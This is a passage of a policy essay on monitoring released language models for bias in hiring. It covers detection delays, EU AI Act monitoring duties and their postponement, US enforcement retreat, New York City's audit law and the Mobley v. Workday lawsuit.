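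Monitoring can supply evidence that no review before release has, because it covers the complete system with its real users, including uses that nobody predicted and changes that people make in response to the model. But it can find a fault only after someone has experienced it, and the delay depends on how much traffic the monitor examines.

Suppose a service gives a billion replies a day and grades 100,000 of them. If a new fault affects one reply in 100,000 and the grader never makes a mistake, monitoring will detect about one case a day. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of detecting at least one case requires 300,000 graded replies, which takes three days. By then, users will have received about 30,000 bad replies.

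Suppose the fault occurs at the same rate but only for a group that receives 2% of the replies. The monitor grades 2,000 of that group's replies a day, so it needs 150 days. About 30,000 bad replies again go out before detection, but they all go to a group one-fiftieth the size. Showing that the group fares worse than others takes far more data than seeing one case. The provider could shorten the delay by grading a larger share of the group's conversations, but only if it knew which conversations were theirs.

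## Who must monitor, and who can act on the findings

Monitoring a released model helps the people it affects only if someone is required to look for faults and someone can order corrections. As of December 2026, European Union law sets detailed duties to monitor AI in fields such as hiring, but most do not apply yet. The United States has no general duty of this kind and relies on lawsuits for much of the monitoring and correction.

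### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). Its strictest rules for individual products cover "high-risk" systems, such as tools that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness.

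Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its risks, examine the data for bias and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider can do this last check itself, without an outside inspector. After release, it must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance under a written monitoring plan. An employer that uses the tool must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks.

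Providers must report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. Bias in a hiring tool could therefore count, but the provider can report it only if somebody discovers it.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a separate chapter, but they cover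 only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that define those systems. In practice, the duty to monitor will probably start on the same dates.

Some systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. A provider with a system already on the market when the rules start can keep selling it without meeting them until the provider significantly changes the design. The amendment leaves open whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as such a change. If it does not, employers could use a hiring tool from 2027 for years outside the new rules, even as its model changed repeatedly.

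A provider can also decide that a system meant for a listed field poses too little risk to count as high-risk. It must still register the system in a public database, but the amendment reduced the information it has to give. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this will make such systems hard for outsiders to track. National authorities can demand the provider's full assessment, but researchers and rejected applicants cannot.

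### The most capable models

Since August 2025, EU rules have required providers of new general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties continue after release.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

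Widespread discrimination could fall under these rules, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. But Raman and colleagues point out that the code of practice for general-purpose models prioritizes serious incidents and malfunctions over the aggregate effects of biased output. A model that slightly lowers one group's scores in millions of decisions might never trigger a report.

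The amendment also makes the AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider made the underlying model. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it, but if another company built one on OpenAI's model, a national authority would. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises and order a company to keep data or give access. It can also charge a company that refuses up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has four months to say whether it will, and the provider may update the model several times in that period.

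### Permission to use sensitive data

EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which an organisation may need to compare groups. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. An amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, but explicitly does not require them to look for bias.

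An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, must not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

An employer could hardly claim to need real applicants' ethnicity for a paired test, but it might need that information to check whether a neutral rule produces unequal results. The ban on sharing would stop the employer from sending the records to the model's provider, which might be the only company able to correct the fault. If the employer corrected the bias and deleted the records, it would have to collect new ones to check the next update.

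According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection bodies had supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply, but their concerns included the wider use of sensitive data.

### The federal retreat in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework addresses risks other than unequal treatment. No general federal law requires a company to test a language model for bias before or after release. Ordinary discrimination law still applies when employers use AI to make decisions, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the part that covers neutral rules that produce unequal results.

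The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. That April, an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close all such investigations. One concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said that the company's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this harmed women more than men. Cross sued the EEOC for dropping the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a judge dismissed the suit in November 2025 and suggested that she sue Amazon directly.

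Congress has not changed Title VII, so people can still sue employers. But an applicant usually sees only a rejection, while the EEOC can demand an employer's records and compare groups. Without the agency, somebody has to suspect a pattern and pay for a lawsuit before seeing the data that would confirm it.

States have partly filled the gap. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. Since October 2025, California regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. New York and New Jersey have recently adopted disparate-impact rules, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

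### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, ethnic group and combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest one, as in the four-fifths rule. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

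The law doesn't require the employer to pass the audit. A company that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, and an annual audit provides little information about a tool whose underlying model changes every few months.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others may not all have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and an employer can conclude that its own tool does not without telling anyone why. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing ignored the law or wasn't covered by it.

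The city has done little to find out whether companies comply. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

### The Workday lawsuit

The most important US case about biased hiring software is against a vendor, not an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and every employer rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

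The dispute so far has mostly been about whether an applicant can sue the vendor. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this could cover Workday because employers had allegedly handed over the traditional task of rejecting applicants to its software. She refused to treat software differently from a human decision-maker because, she wrote, doing so could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws", as Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports. The EEOC had supported Mobley on this point that April, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

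Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that she relied partly on the number and speed of the rejections, some of which arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had said its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

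In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though employers cannot see how its software reaches its recommendations. Chang's reason is that agency law requires only a right of control, which employers keep even if they seldom use it. An employer can switch off a feature, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang also argues that the federal retreat does not weaken the case, because the vendor's liability comes from the wording of Title VII and older common law, not from the guidance the EEOC withdrew. This answers the argument about the EEOC well, but no appeal court has yet ruled on the question.

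The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case to California law. Workday argued that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were. Lin held instead that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the decisions, and that California law can apply because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. The applicants therefore do not have to prove a separate case against each employer. She also rejected some additions to the lawsuit, including a claim that Workday had discriminated when it used the tools to hire its own staff. On 6 July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims.

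None of these decisions establishes that the provider of a general-purpose model is liable when another company builds a hiring tool on that model. Chang distinguishes vendors that take part in the decision from those that only supply a tool, such as a database that does not score people. A language model that scores applicants does more than a database, but its provider may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

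### Reasons not to look

The case also shows how hard it is for applicants to get evidence. Workday tests its tools for bias, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege allowed it to keep the results secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over data on applicants, because its customers control that data. Maatman and colleagues note that some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday instead.

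Maatman and colleagues advise employers to have lawyers direct their bias tests to get the same protection. A company can still correct the faults these tests find, but nobody outside learns of them. A company that tests openly risks giving evidence to future plaintiffs, a risk it can avoid by not testing.

The law can change these incentives. When an employer defends itself against a discrimination claim, California's regulations allow courts to consider whether it tested for bias and how well. The Workday tests stayed secret partly because the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Companies would probably find it harder to keep such tests from applicants if a law required them to submit the data.

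### A proposal for a new oversight body

*Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) proposes that the US monitor and investigate general-purpose models after release, possibly through a new agency. It argues that one model can cause related harms in many sectors at once, and that regulators should be able to hold the developer responsible. An employment regulator might see a fault in hiring and a bank regulator a fault in lending, without either realising that the same update caused both.

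Critics can object that such a body would duplicate the work of regulators who already know their fields. A specialist in language models may not be a good judge of whether a medical difference is justified. The paper proposes adding the new body alongside the existing regulators, which would limit the duplication but require the two to share their findings.

Monitoring also costs money. Stein and colleagues warn that if the companies pay, they may do the work poorly unless they have a reason to do it well, and independent monitors need funding and access. A regulator that promises companies full confidentiality may end up protecting their commercial interests at the expense of public safety.

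A more serious objection is that monitoring how people use chatbots could become government surveillance. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, accept that government scanning of conversations would limit political freedom, especially under an authoritarian government. They mention that such monitoring could be restricted to autonomous agents and high-risk industries.

A regulator could instead collect aggregate data on how models are used. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest collecting similar figures on which industries use a model and for what. These figures would show if hundreds of employers depended on one model, but not whether it treated their applicants equally. They would also leave out people who run downloaded models on their own computers. The regulator could use the figures to decide which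 models to test for hiring bias, without reading anyone's conversations.

### The comparison with drug safety

Supporters of such monitoring often point to medicines. In the US, a company must show that a drug is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it, and must then report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days. The regulator can add a warning to the label or, in extreme cases, remove the drug from the market. Stein and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring at least partly effective, and more effective when a report leads to a response set in advance.

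The comparison between drugs and language models fails in several ways. A manufacturer cannot change a drug's active ingredient without new approval, so reports from different years concern the same substance, whereas reports about a language model from March and June may describe different systems under the same name. A patient with a damaged heart knows that something is wrong and sees a doctor who can report it, while a job applicant to whom a model gives a slightly lower score does neither.

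Withdrawing a model is a cruder remedy than withdrawing a drug. Taking a general-purpose model off the market because of bias in hiring would also take it from people who use it to translate letters. A ban on one use, like a warning on a drug's label, would fit the harm better. But a provider can correct a hosted model much faster than a manufacturer can recall pills. OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT's users to the earlier version of GPT-4o.

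### A biased update, from detection to correction

Suppose that 400 employers use a screening tool that one company built on another company's language model. Each employer receives 200 applications a month from people under 40 and 200 from older people, and the tool passes 30% of both groups. Then the model's provider releases an update, and the tool passes only 27% of the older applicants while still passing 30% of the younger ones. The older group's pass rate is 0.9 times the younger group's, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but across all the employers 2,400 more older applicants a month lose their chance of an interview.

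At the usual 5% significance level, an employer needs about 3,500 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and it takes nearly 18 months to receive that many. The screening company receives them in less than two days, so it could find the fault quickly if it knew applicants' ages and compared the groups' results. The table shows what each party could notice and what EU law will require once the high-risk rules for hiring apply.

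| Party | What it could notice | Duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A rejection | None, but can complain to an authority |
| Employer | A gap after 18 months | Monitor the tool and report a serious incident |
| Screening company | A gap within two days | Monitor the tool and report a serious incident |
| Model provider | Little, unless it tests hiring | Give the screening company the information it needs |

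If the model is among the most capable, its provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. A national authority could order the screening company to correct or withdraw the tool, and the AI Office could act against the model if its provider had broken the rules for such models. An equality body, which enforces discrimination law, could ask the national authority for the tool's documents. But until December 2027, anyone who wants the tool corrected must rely mainly on ordinary discrimination law.

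In the US, no general law requires these companies to report the gap. New York City's auditors would not have to compare results by age, and the EEOC has closed its disparate-impact investigations. The employers could stop using the tool, and the screening company could return to the older version of the model if the provider still offered it. If they did nothing, a state agency could investigate under its own law, or an applicant could sue and ask a court to order a change. Mobley's case has lasted almost four years without a ruling on whether the software discriminates. In that time, the faulty update would have affected about 110,000 older applicants, at 2,400 a month.
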